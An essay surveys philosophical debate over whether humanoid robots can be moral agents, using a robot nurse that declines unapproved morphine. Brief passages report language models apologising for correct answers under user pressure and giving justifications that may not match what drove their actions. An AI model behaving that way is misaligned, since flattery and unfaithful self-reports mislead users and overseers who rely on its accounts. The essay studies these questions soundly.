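# Can humanoid robots be moral agents? Inner attitudes, outward conduct and the evidence for each

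## What it means to ask whether a robot is a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons, and that others can hold to duties and praise or blame for what it does. Adult human beings are the standard example. Whether a robot could be one is a question in machine ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with machines built to take moral considerations into account. The field is young. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle counted 41 academic works on robots and ethics from before 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 170 from the next five years. Some philosophers think that reliably good conduct is what matters. Others hold that moral agency also requires something inner, such as a conscience, an intention or consciousness.

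Malle raises a case that shows the difference. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, but the supervising doctor, who would have to approve the dose, is unavailable. Malle leaves open what the robot should do. Suppose that it is humanoid and acts as a careful nurse might. It declines to give the dose, explains that more morphine could slow the patient's breathing dangerously and that it has no authority to give any without the doctor, and calls for help until somebody comes. A visitor watching would find little to fault in its conduct.

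Very different things could produce this conduct. The robot might run on a fixed table of rules. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes a table in which each line pairs a current state with an incoming signal and fixes the machine's output and next state: (S, I) → (O, S′). One line could specify that when someone requests a controlled drug and the robot is in the state "no approval on file", it refuses, records an explanation and calls the ward desk. An engineer would have written that line months earlier, and nothing in the robot would stand for pain or danger.

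The robot might instead predict the outcome of each action available to it. It estimates the chance that another dose will stop the man's breathing, how long the doctor will take, and how much pain the man will suffer while he waits. It weighs these and refuses the dose because refusing and calling for help has the best expected outcome. If the facts were different, the robot might act differently, whereas a rule table can adjust to different facts only if someone foresaw them and wrote a rule for them.

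Alternatively, a human nurse in another room might be steering the robot's body and speaking through its loudspeaker. She cares that the man is in pain and hates refusing him, but does so because she believes the dose would harm him.

The man in the bed sees and hears the same thing in each case. Malle argues that human behaviour is too variable for pre-programmed responses to keep up with, which suggests that longer observation would eventually expose the rule table. But he also expects robots of the near future to work in narrow roles, where they need far fewer norms, and on a quiet ward a long table might go undetected for years. Telling the weighing program from the nurse is harder still, because both respond to changes in the facts.

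### Agents, patients and human-shaped bodies

The man in the bed is a moral patient, a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can itself do wrong. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) writes that agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients but not agents. Philosophers normally assume that every agent is also a patient. A robot that weighed reasons well but felt nothing would cast doubt on that assumption.

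The word "agent" also has a weaker sense. Müller notes that several authors borrow this sense from software engineering, where questions of responsibility and rights do not come up. The robot at the bedside is an agent in this sense, and so is much ordinary software.

*Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) reports that researchers are reluctant to define "robot". Those who do usually mean an embodied machine that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings through actuators to perform some task. A humanoid robot is one with a roughly human body shape, whatever software controls it. NAO and Pepper, two well-known models, have stylised bodies, while Erica closely resembles a woman. Humanoids make up a minuscule portion of all robots, according to Müller. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, is shaped like a hockey puck.

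Body shape cannot settle whether a robot is a moral agent, because the rule table, the weighing program and the nurse's remote link would all fit into the same shell, and the weighing program could also run in a cabinet on wheels. A human shape does change how onlookers react. People readily attribute human qualities to things that look or talk as they do, a habit called anthropomorphism. When Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia an honorary citizen, Nyholm and his co-authors recount, critics complained that the robot's presentation suggested a far more advanced artificial intelligence than it had.

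### Chakraborty's input and output

In *Can humanoid robots be moral?*, the philosopher Sanjit Chakraborty (2018) calls an agent's outward practice the "output" of morality and the inner attitudes behind it the "input". At the bedside, the refusal, the explanation and the call for help are output. The input would be whatever concern, intention or sense of right and wrong produced them. In his abstract, moral responsibility depends on both. Later in the paper, he emphasizes the inner side much more and treats responsibility as a kind of thought rather than an outward practice. He accepts that humanoid robots resemble human beings on the outside but denies that they have the input, chiefly because he thinks they have no conscience.

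Engineers use the words "input" and "output" differently. To them, input is what enters the system from outside, such as the sound of the patient's voice or a reading from the drug cabinet, and output is what the system sends back, such as a spoken sentence or a command to a motor. Misselhorn's machine table uses the words this way, as does Chakraborty himself in a passage on Alan Turing's machines. But input in Chakraborty's moral sense starts inside the agent, so a robot could have none of it even while receiving a great deal of input from outside.

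His view is an inner-attitude account, one that holds that moral agency requires certain inner states. The opposing conduct accounts hold that it depends only on what a system observably does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give the best-known defence of a conduct account.

### Judging an act and judging an agent

Kant illustrates the contrast between outward conduct and inner attitudes in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) with a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. His customers are served honestly, but Kant denies that this is enough to show that he acts on a principle of honesty, because where trade is brisk, his own interest requires fair prices. In Kant's terms, the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

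Kant also has a practical reason for caring about the gap. Right conduct that rests on some other ground is "contingent and precarious", because the same ground will at other times lead to wrong conduct. A shopkeeper who is honest for profit may stop being honest when honesty is no longer profitable. The rule table raises a similar worry, because it may stop giving the right refusal when the ward differs from the one its engineers had in mind.

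By Kant's standard, though, the nurse would differ from the machines because she acts from duty, not because she feels for the man. Some people, he writes, take an inner delight in helping others, and their help deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. Their help gains moral worth when they are so overcome by grief that other people's distress no longer moves them, but they help anyway because it is a duty. So two philosophers may agree that moral agency requires something inside the agent but disagree about what it is, and a discovery about feelings in machines would matter to one of them but not the other.

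The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill holds in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that motive does not affect the morality of an action, though it greatly affects the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning person does right, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. On this view, a hospital committee could largely decide whether the refusal of morphine was right without examining the robot's inner workings.

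Even Mill's judgement of acts depends partly on what is in the agent's mind. A clergyman put to him the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant performs a different act from an ordinary rescuer, not the same act from a worse motive, because the rescue is only the first step. For Mill, the morality of an action depends on the intention, or what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. A nurse who refuses the morphine because she fears for her licence has a less admirable motive than one who fears for the patient, but she does the same thing. A nurse who refuses so that the pain will drive the man to sign over his house is doing something else. The committee would therefore have to ask what plan, if any, the refusal was part of.

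Judging the act means asking whether the robot was right to refuse, given the pain, the risk and the missing approval. The answer can be yes and still leave open how to judge the robot as an agent, which depends on whether it deserves credit for refusing and whether anyone could fairly have blamed it if it had handed over a fatal dose.

The shopkeeper example only partly applies to robots. He earns no moral credit for his prices, but he is still a moral agent, because he could have acted from duty and we would blame him if he cheated the child. He lacks a good motive on a particular occasion, whereas the robot may lack the capacity to have any motive, and one act, however admirable, cannot show that it has that capacity. Mill thought good actions were the best proof of a good character in the long run. That seems right for beings that have a character, but whether the robot has one is the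 question at issue.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The scale of ethical machines that philosophers cite most often comes from James Moor of Dartmouth College. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety, built into their design. Moor mentions cash machines that pay out the right amount and aircraft systems that warn of a collision. Müller gives an example closer to a robot, a safe autopilot. The care robot with the rule table is also an implicit ethical agent. Misselhorn doubts that either kind should be called an agent, since whatever is good or bad about such devices comes from the people who design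 or use them.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that this law might lead robots to roam the world preventing harm. It would also be little help to the care robot, since giving the dose risks one harm and refusing it prolongs another. Real attempts are more modest. Misselhorn mentions a prototype Roomba with an ethics module that takes the lives of animals into account, including that of a ladybird on the carpet. The care robot would be an explicit ethical agent if it weighed the patient's pain against the danger to his breathing.

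Moor says that such machines act *from* ethics and not merely according to it, which sounds much like Kant. Misselhorn accepts the likeness only in part. She places explicit agents between the prudent merchant and the person who acts from duty, because they can recognize moral considerations as such but have no will, and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. She is willing to call them functional moral agents, but she denies that they are morally responsible for what they do. Anyone who reserves "moral agent" for beings we can rightly blame will say that they are not moral agents. Part of the disagreement over whether artificial moral agents are possible is about what "moral agent" means.

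Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means that their thoughts are about things. Moor's example is normal adult humans. No existing robot is a full ethical agent, but fiction has candidates, such as the factory robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), who come to want their freedom. Moor doubts that robots will reach this level in the foreseeable future, if ever, and advises researchers to aim for explicit agents. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, adds that the steps between levels are very unequal, with a "huge gulf" before the last, because he thinks a full agent would almost certainly need something like human intelligence. However, intelligence is not among Moor's criteria for full agents, and a machine might gain that intelligence without coming any closer to consciousness.

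Moor also proposes testing a robot by asking it to justify its decisions and checking whether its justifications match those of good human decision-makers. He prefers this to comparing the decisions themselves with people's, because people disagree about ethics. The test was demanding in 2009, but it is less so now that language models, AI systems trained to continue text, also plan and direct the actions of robots. Such a model can give a persuasive justification for almost any refusal. This is some evidence that the system can handle moral considerations in words, but the considerations it cites may not be the ones that led it to withhold the morphine.

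### What each kind of evidence can reach

Conceptual argument can work out what moral agency requires, including whether it requires a conscience, but we have to examine a particular robot to find out whether it has one. Behavioural experiments can test whether a robot responds to reasons, which means recognising considerations for and against an act and changing its conduct accordingly. They can distinguish a program that follows a short table of rules from one that weighs outcomes. Someone who thinks moral agency depends on outward conduct may want little more evidence than that.

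Researchers can also take measurements inside an AI model to look for a functional state, meaning one defined by its causes and effects, and test whether it plays the role of an intention when the robot refuses. These measurements do not settle whether there is anything it is like to be in that state, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, so they would only partly capture the difference between the weighing program and the nurse who minds. Studies of how people judge robots show when people blame a machine, but people can blame a machine that does not deserve it. Records of real accidents show whom courts, companies and regulators hold to account, often long before anyone has decided what kind of agent the machine was.

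## The argument that robots lack a conscience

Chakraborty describes a moral agent as a conscious human being who has a sense of right and wrong and intends to act on it. If that were a definition, no robot could qualify, whatever its abilities, simply because it is not human. He does offer reasons, though he numbers only two of them and scatters the others through the paper. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

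1. People acquire moral concepts by growing up in a society and sharing its language, and robots have no such history.
2. Nobody can hold a belief, moral or otherwise, without understanding that it might be false, and robots do not understand this.
3. Promises and other everyday dealings depend on conditions that nobody states, and robots cannot grasp them.
4. A moral agent knows its own beliefs directly, without inferring them, and robots have no such knowledge.
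5. A moral agent could have acted badly, and a robot whose program allows only good acts could not.

The conclusion is that humanoid robots are not moral agents. Each of the five premises combines a requirement for moral agency with a claim that robots fail to meet it, so a critic can dispute either the requirement or the claim. The critic has to rebut all five premises, because failing a single genuine requirement would be enough to disqualify a robot.

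### Conscience and docility

Chakraborty holds that some of the attitudes that make up conscience are innate, given to us by our biology, and that we acquire others by living among people. He adds that society could never supply all of it, because morality also belongs to a person's understanding of herself. On this view, a robot that had only memorised the rules of its ward would lack a conscience. It is less clear why the innate part has to be biological. Engineers could give a robot some starting dispositions, such as a strong tendency to avoid injuring people, and let it learn the rest. Chakraborty hints at an objection when he calls a machine's intelligence "injected", and other philosophers have developed a similar idea into a full argument about designers.

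Chakraborty also takes up the psychologist Jonathan Baron's suggestion that conscience is part of docility, meaning a propensity to be influenced by others. This is a good quality in a child, who takes correction and comes to feel bad about things she once did without thinking. But Chakraborty then calls robots "docile automata" and in the same sentence denies that other machines can influence them. By his own definition, a being closed to influence is not docile. He seems to have slipped into the everyday sense of the word, in which a docile animal is one that gives no trouble. On that reading, he can consistently claim that robots obey but cannot be taught.

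The claim fits a robot that runs on a fixed rule table, but it fits a language model badly, because developers train the model on human writing and then adjust it in response to people's judgements of its answers. Some of the text they use also comes from other models. Chakraborty could reply that this is only a more elaborate way of installing a program, since nothing in the machine realises what is happening to it. The dispute would then be about self-understanding rather than openness to influence.

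His concessions also mean that his argument has to depend mostly on the premise about self-knowledge. He allows that a robot's sensors may distinguish the facts that make an act right from those that make it wrong, such as the fact that a dose would stop someone's breathing, but he thinks sensors could not give a robot the ideas of liberty, justice or equality. In his conclusion he supposes for the sake of argument that some robots can tell right from wrong, and he accepts that engineers could program a robot to display empathy. Even then, he says, the robot would probably not think of itself as having a conscience.

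### Language and the possibility of error

The word "cruel" illustrates the premise about moral concepts. Chakraborty follows his mentor, the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in treating it as a thick ethical term, which both describes and evaluates. A parent who says that her child's teacher is very cruel has already criticised him, both as a teacher and as a man. Nobody could learn to use the word from a list of physical features, because a learner has to pick up how a community judges people. Chakraborty thinks that a robot, which belongs to no community, can at best form "proto-concepts" that resemble ours.

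Chakraborty's abstract contrasts linguistic human beings with "non-linguistic humanoid robots". That was a fair description of most robots in 2018. The language models of 2025 and 2026, some of which direct robots, can discuss at length whether an act was cruel, and they can also use "cruel" as a historian might, mainly to describe a king's reign. They learned this from an enormous written record of people judging one another. Chakraborty approves of the physicist Frank Wilczek's remark that artificial intelligence is "an artefact of particular human culture" and reflects its values, which is hard to reconcile with Chakraborty's own claim that robots have no cultural background.

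Chakraborty could answer that reading about a culture is different from growing up in it. A child who says something cruel sees her friend's face fall, and the friend may refuse to play with her the next day. A model has only read about such experiences. If the requirement concerns the speaker's past in this way, a model cannot meet it, however fluent it is. But Chakraborty would then need to explain why the past matters if the resulting abilities are the same. He gives part of an explanation when he discusses a program that translates English sentences into Bengali. He argues that the program does not understand the sentences because it has no acquaintance with the things the words refer to. A care robot with cameras and hands is better placed to gain that acquaintance.

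*Challenges for a Humanoid Robot*, a 2011 essay from the National Humanities Center, defends a more generous view of meaning. A piece of wood is a rook because of how players may move it in chess. Similarly, a noise is a word because of its connections to what the speaker detects, says and does. A robot means something by "I am in the sick bay" if it says so only when it is there and acts accordingly. The essay makes an exception for words such as "pain". A robot that has never felt pain does not fully understand the word, and at best knows that people go to great lengths to avoid whatever it refers to. For the man begging for morphine, this is the word that matters most. Someone sympathetic to Chakraborty could therefore give up the general claim about language and defend a narrower one about suffering, which would rest on consciousness rather than linguistic history.

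The premise about error comes from Donald Davidson, whom Chakraborty quotes: "Someone cannot have a belief unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken". Davidson distinguishes discriminating between things from classifying them. A drug cabinet that gives one signal for morphine and another for saline discriminates. If a smudged label sets off the wrong signal, the nurse will call it a mistake, but nothing in the cabinet treats it as one. The nurse classifies the vial as morphine, which means she applies a concept to it and can discover that she applied it wrongly. Chakraborty thinks that robots, like the cabinet, only discriminate.

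A robot that runs on a language model can do much more than the cabinet. It can report that it misread the label, withdraw the resulting advice, and point out that the night nurse, who saw only the first report, probably still believes it. This looks like a grasp of the difference between truth and belief. But such models sometimes apologise for correct answers when a user insists that the answers are wrong, so some of their self-correction may be a response to the user's displeasure rather than to the facts. Good tests could separate the two patterns, and to that extent performance is evidence for or against the premise.

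The requirement is also open to question. If Davidson is right, infants and animals have no beliefs. Chakraborty accepts that children and animals lack attitudes of this kind, though elsewhere he says that animals can think. Anyone who is sure that a dog believes its owner is at the door will conclude that belief requires less than Davidson supposes. A moral agent might still need to understand error, since it must be able to see that it acted wrongly, but understanding error would not therefore be required for having beliefs.

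### Promises with unstated conditions

Chakraborty says that no humanoid robot can grasp a *ceteris paribus* clause, the unspoken condition that a promise holds only if other things remain equal. He takes the idea from Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics*. In his example, the Indian Institute of Advanced Study in Shimla invites him to speak at a conference and offers to cover his flight and lodging. Once he accepts, each side can count on the other, even if they have never met. Both also understand, without saying so, that he can stay away without breaking his word if he falls ill or a strike closes the roads.

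The example does count against rule tables, which cover only the cases their engineers foresaw. A landslide on the road to Shimla would excuse him, and so would a headache that turned out to be the start of meningitis, but a mild headache would not. People can easily tell such cases apart without ever having been given a list.

Language models cast more doubt on this premise than on any of the others. If someone describes the landslide to a current model and asks whether the speaker broke his promise, the model will normally answer that he did not, and may add that he should let the organisers know. It can also judge excuses that no programmer thought of, and it can handle another exception that Chakraborty reserves for human beings: one drop of water added to another makes a single drop, although one and one make two. The claim that robots cannot grasp such unstated conditions at all is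 therefore now much less plausible. But a robot that can grasp them will not necessarily apply them when it has to act, and a model that explains them well may still miss an obvious one on a busy ward.

A robot may be able to judge other people's promises without being bound by its own. Suppose the robot nurse tells the patient that it will be back with the doctor in ten minutes, but a supervisor then sends it to another ward. A human nurse would owe him an explanation. The robot might return and apologise, and a hospital could measure how reliably it did so. But the robot would owe him the apology only if it were capable of making a promise, and its skill with exceptions does not show whether it is.

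### Knowing one's own beliefs

Chakraborty holds that no humanoid robot could ever know its own beliefs the way a person does. A person ordinarily just knows what she believes, while others have to work it out from what she says and does. Even if she mistakenly believes that whales are fish, she is right that she believes it. Conscience depends on self-knowledge because an agent who applies a sense of right and wrong to her own acts has to know what she was doing and why.

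But the requirement is too strong as stated. People often learn their own motives by inference, and sometimes from somebody else. A nurse may notice only when she looks back over a month of shifts that she has been avoiding one patient, and conclude that she did so because he reminds her of her father. Her conscience can still trouble her about it. She may need some direct self-knowledge, because she has to know what she now thinks of her conduct, but this is much less than general authority over her own mind.

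Almost any robot also has direct access to its own states in a trivial sense. The robot with the rule table reads its current state from memory and infers nothing. Chakraborty clearly means more than this, but he describes what is missing mostly as experiences of realising and feeling, so the premise again depends on consciousness.

Robots' improved conversation is only weak evidence against his argument, because a language model could produce sentences about its beliefs and regrets whether or not anything inside it corresponded to them. To find out whether anything does, researchers have to compare a model's reports about itself with its internal states, and some have begun to do so.

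### A robot that can do only good

The last premise, about freedom, is that a moral agent consistently acts well but could also act badly. Chakraborty therefore denies that a robot whose program permitted only good acts would be a moral agent. Few real robots are limited in this way, because nobody knows how to write a program that covers every good possibility, and a robot that runs on a learned model will sometimes do wrong. But Chakraborty requires the agent to choose between good and bad, so a malfunction would not count as the ability to act badly.

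The requirement closely resembles what Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have avoided it. Frankfurt thought that nearly everyone accepted this principle and that it was false. In his best-known case, a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black can tell from a twitch in Jones's face what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will force him into it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides on the action for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet it would be odd to excuse him, since everything happened just as it would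 have without Black.

Philosophers have argued over this case ever since, and one difficulty is the twitch. If it guarantees Jones's decision, then something had already determined that decision, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently. David Widerker and Robert Kane argued that such cases are fundamentally flawed, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new one designed to escape their objections. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects the use of such cases altogether, even though its author agrees with Frankfurt's side that responsibility is compatible with determinism. It argues that anyone who starts from the ordinary view that responsibility requires alternatives should not change her mind because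 of these cases.

Even if Frankfurt is right about Jones, the case does not transfer easily to a robot, because Black plays no part in what Jones does, whereas the robot's program produces its good conduct. Frankfurt's proposed replacement principle is more useful here. He suggests that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. If he acted because he really wanted to, he may still be responsible, even if circumstances left him no alternative and helped to bring about the act. So we would have to ask whether the robot refused the morphine only because its program left it no choice, or also because it wanted the man to live. Chakraborty's premise about alternatives then becomes a question of whether the robot has wants.

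Susan Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, raises a different doubt about the premise by arguing that praise and blame have different requirements. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible for it even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have acted differently. *Freedom and Reason* reports that Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. We do not think less of a nurse because she could not bring herself to withhold pain relief from a patient until he signed over his house. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a restricted version of this asymmetry, arguing that moral norms sometimes forbid us even to treat an action as an option. A nurse who seriously weighed the house against the man's pain would already have gone wrong,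 even if she then decided to help him.

If Wolf is right, the inability to do wrong does not in itself disqualify a robot from being a moral agent. It would still have to act for the right reasons, and following a rule table written by somebody else hardly counts as acting for reasons at all. On her view, a robot that did act for the right reasons but could never choose to do wrong would be a moral agent and could earn praise for its good acts. But if a fault led it to harm someone, nobody could fairly blame it, because it could not have done otherwise.

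Chakraborty is uneasy about giving robots the alternatives he says they lack. He argues, in Kant's terms, that if engineers built a robot with rational moral agency and creativity, we would have to treat it as an end and no longer as a means. A hospital could not simply use such a robot as equipment, because the robot would have claims of its own. Its interests might also conflict with ours, and Chakraborty admits he fears what a superintelligent robot might do with its creative capacities. These are reasons to hesitate before building a moral agent, but they do not show that building one is impossible.

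### The designer argument

A robot might meet all of these requirements and still have an excuse. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, lists three conditions for being responsible: the agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm may follow. His objection to holding machines responsible is about control, and he grants that a machine could meet the other two conditions. We hold companies responsible although they have no consciousness of their own, because their policies and decision procedures serve as their intentions and knowledge, and a machine's memory and rules could do the same.

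Suppose that X wants Z to suffer, and secretly limits Y to actions that will hurt Z. Y can ruin Z's reputation or empty his bank account, but cannot leave him alone. Courtenage thinks that Y may still be responsible, because Y may have wanted to hurt Z anyway. Now suppose that X instead manipulates Y's beliefs and desires until Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harming Z. Courtenage thinks that Y is not responsible in this case, because although Y freely does what Y wants, X has caused Y to want it. Kane calls this kind of manipulation covert nonconstraining control.

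Courtenage argues that designing a machine is like manipulating a person. People build a machine to achieve a goal of their own, and they decide what it seeks and how it ranks its options so that they can be confident it will achieve that goal. The care robot seeks to prevent overdoses because a company wanted a robot that would. Like a manipulated person, the machine is unaware of this influence, and its excuse is permanent because the design fixes its entire will.

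He argues that adding a random element would not help, because the designers would have decided to put it there and the machine would not intend the results. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, since it would choose changes by the standards it started with. People design companies too, but a company has human members whose wills its founders did not create. These members can bring in their own values and change the company's aims, so the founders' influence is never total.

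Courtenage's argument is broader than Chakraborty's because it would apply even to a robot that had the inner attitudes Chakraborty says are missing. It concerns where those attitudes came from. Two robots could have identical behavior and internal states, yet only one might have the excuse. No test of their conduct would reveal the difference, nor would measuring their internal states, unless the measurement came with a record of how each robot acquired its values.

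### Whether upbringing excuses people too

One reply is that people do not choose their first values either. Parents and teachers instil many of them before a child can assess them, and her genes shape how she responds. If implanted values excuse the robot, they seem to excuse everyone. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe object that a condition that excludes machines because somebody designed them will fail to separate them from human beings, our standard example of moral agents.

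Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, takes up this challenge with cases from the literature on free will. In one of them, by Alfred Mele, a dean admires a hard-working philosopher named Ann and despairs of her colleague Beth, who prefers a varied life. He hires scientists to give Ann's values to Beth. Beth is surprised by the change but fully endorses it. Many philosophers think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth is not, though their minds are now alike in every way that seems to matter. In another of Mele's cases, a being called Diana assembles a human embryo, atom by atom, so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will decide thirty years later to do exactly what she wants. Ernie is closer to a robot than Beth is, because he never had any earlier values for Diana to override.

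Frankfurt takes what philosophers call the hard line. In later work that Gudmunsen quotes, he says that a manipulator could create a morally free agent, because what matters is what we are, not how we came to be that way. On this view Beth and Ernie are both responsible, and a robot with the right attitudes would be too. John Martin Fischer excuses Beth but not Ernie, arguing that Ernie's way of reasoning has been his own from the start. This argument would also support holding the robot responsible. Derk Pereboom disagrees, and describes a man whom neuroscientists program at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, so that he eventually commits a murder. Pereboom cannot see why it should matter whether they programmed him forty years before the killing or a few seconds before.

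Gudmunsen wants to excuse Beth, Ernie and the robot without excusing everybody else. He proposes that an agent is not responsible for an act if the act's causal source is another agent's action. The causal source is the factor most strongly and reliably connected with the act across different circumstances. On this view, an ordinary upbringing does not excuse people. Their parents may be the source of a few habits and tastes, but much of what they do has its source in their own deliberation, in chance or in evolved dispositions. Indoctrination by a cult from birth might excuse a child. Most robots are excused too, because their designers would have adjusted the design to get the same result if conditions had been different.

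The proposal implies that if a freak electrical field had changed Beth's values, and not scientists, she would be responsible for what she did afterwards. Gudmunsen accepts this implication, but it is hard to believe. If we excuse Beth because her new values are not really hers, it should make no difference whether scientists or an electrical field produced them.

It is also uncertain how the test applies to a language model. Gudmunsen says that when a system is produced by ordinary machine learning, its designers are the causal source of what it does. This is plausible where the developers aimed at a particular result. If they wanted a robot that refuses unapproved drugs, they would have kept training it until it did. It is less plausible for behaviour that they never foresaw and could not easily have produced on purpose. The robot might then have the weakest excuse for its unexpected acts,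 including some of its worst. Gudmunsen could still trace many of these acts to the developers, since he does not require that a designer intended the result, but someone would have to examine the causes case by case.

Courtenage also allows for a possible exception. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how from the people it meets. Such a design might be weak enough to leave the robot responsible for what it did, much as a good education leaves a pupil free. He does not say how to measure a design's strength, and he admits that the dividing line is unclear. But if there is a line, having a designer is not enough to excuse a robot, and his conclusion applies only to machines whose makers bind them closely to a goal, rather than to machines in general.

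The National Humanities Center essay accepts the comparison with upbringing but still allows for blame. Neither robots nor humans made themselves, so it makes no sense to blame either for what they are, but it can still make sense to blame them for what they do. The essay applies this only to an imagined generation of robots that can feel remorse and wounded pride. If a robot without feelings gave the patient a fatal dose, the hospital should send it back to the factory, as it would a faulty vacuum cleaner.

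## Whether moral agency needs consciousness and intention

The advice to send an unfeeling robot back to the factory assumes that it makes no sense to blame something that cannot feel blamed. The philosopher Kenneth Himma defends a similar assumption in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009). He thinks a moral agent needs two capacities. First, it must choose its acts freely, unlike a man who lashes out because someone has injected him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. Second, it must know right from wrong. This means understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and basic principles, such as not harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. The agent must also recognize which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

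Neither capacity is defined in terms of consciousness, but Himma thinks that both presuppose it. Moral agents are accountable, and he argues that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. A machine that could not have such states would therefore not be a moral agent, however sophisticated its computations. Himma concludes that whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious.

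His claim about praise and censure is the easiest to dispute, because people censure for several purposes. A ward manager who reprimands a nurse may want her to feel ashamed, but he also wants her to act differently next time and the patient's family to know that the hospital considers what happened wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a similar point about military robots: because they will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should want them to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. Blame could then be useful even if the robot felt nothing.

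Himma could reply that this is only correction, and that we also correct dogs without holding them morally accountable. He seems right about punishment, since locking up a machine that cannot mind it would achieve very little. But someone can be to blame even when censuring them is useless. We can judge that a dead general was to blame for a massacre, although he can no longer hear us. The general could feel shame when he gave the order, so the example does not refute Himma. It does show that Himma needs more than the pointlessness of censuring a machine to conclude that the machine is not to blame.

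### Intending to act

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, centres her argument on intention. She takes from the philosophy of action five conditions that behaviour must meet before we can evaluate it morally as an action. The agent must have internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires; it must do something outwardly; the internal states must cause what it does; the behaviour must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, an internal state causes an outward event that harms a patient. She denies that computers meet the first, because the internal states must be mental and must include an "intending to act".

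Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. In her view, John freely formed an intention that Jack did not. She admits that this kind of freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks that morality and accountability would be incoherent without it.

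Johnson holds that machines do have purposes, which they get from the people who design and use them. A landmine is built to explode under pressure. Years after a war, a child steps on one and dies. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the intentions of the designers and soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson therefore says that designer, artefact and user act together. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better with each attempt, because people programmed even the way it learns. She calls such systems moral entities, which matter morally in a way that stones do not, but denies that they are moral agents on their own.

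This account suits the landmine, but Johnson also claims that computers can *never* be independent moral agents, which is much harder to establish. She considers the suggestion that some neural networks are non-deterministic, as she thinks people are, and replies that we cannot know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike in the way that matters. But then we also cannot know that machines lack the relevant freedom.

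John and Jack may not need such freedom. Someone who believes that responsibility is compatible with determinism will explain the difference between the men by saying, for example, that Jack is more squeamish or that he thought of Mary's children at the last moment. On this view, an intention is an ordinary working part of a mind, a state that commits an agent to a plan and guides what it does next. A care robot might decide to fetch the doctor, stick to this while other patients call out to it, and look for the stairs when the lift is out of order. Something in the robot would then function as an intention. Johnson could still say that the plan really belongs to the robot's makers, but she would then be relying on an argument about designers, like Courtenage's, rather than on the absence of intention.

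### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer two objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Both objections are meant to apply even to a weapon as reliable as a good soldier. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think the usual objections are too contingent, because they depend on shortcomings that engineers may one day fix. For example, a robot that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian today may be able to in ten years.

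One argument is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because they can only follow rules, and moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules that anyone could apply mechanically. Many philosophers accept that moral judgement cannot be reduced to such rules, including some who put principles at the centre of ethics. Mill wrote that no rule of conduct can be framed so well that it needs no exceptions, and a Kantian needs judgement to work out what principle she is acting on.

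The claim about machines is weaker, because "rule" can mean a program instruction or a moral rule. Every program follows instructions, but these need not be moral rules. The instructions that run a language model mostly tell a computer to multiply and add numbers, and none of them is about lying or killing. The model's answer to a moral question depends on what it has learned from a vast number of examples. The fact that it runs on instructions does not show whether it has acquired anything like judgement.

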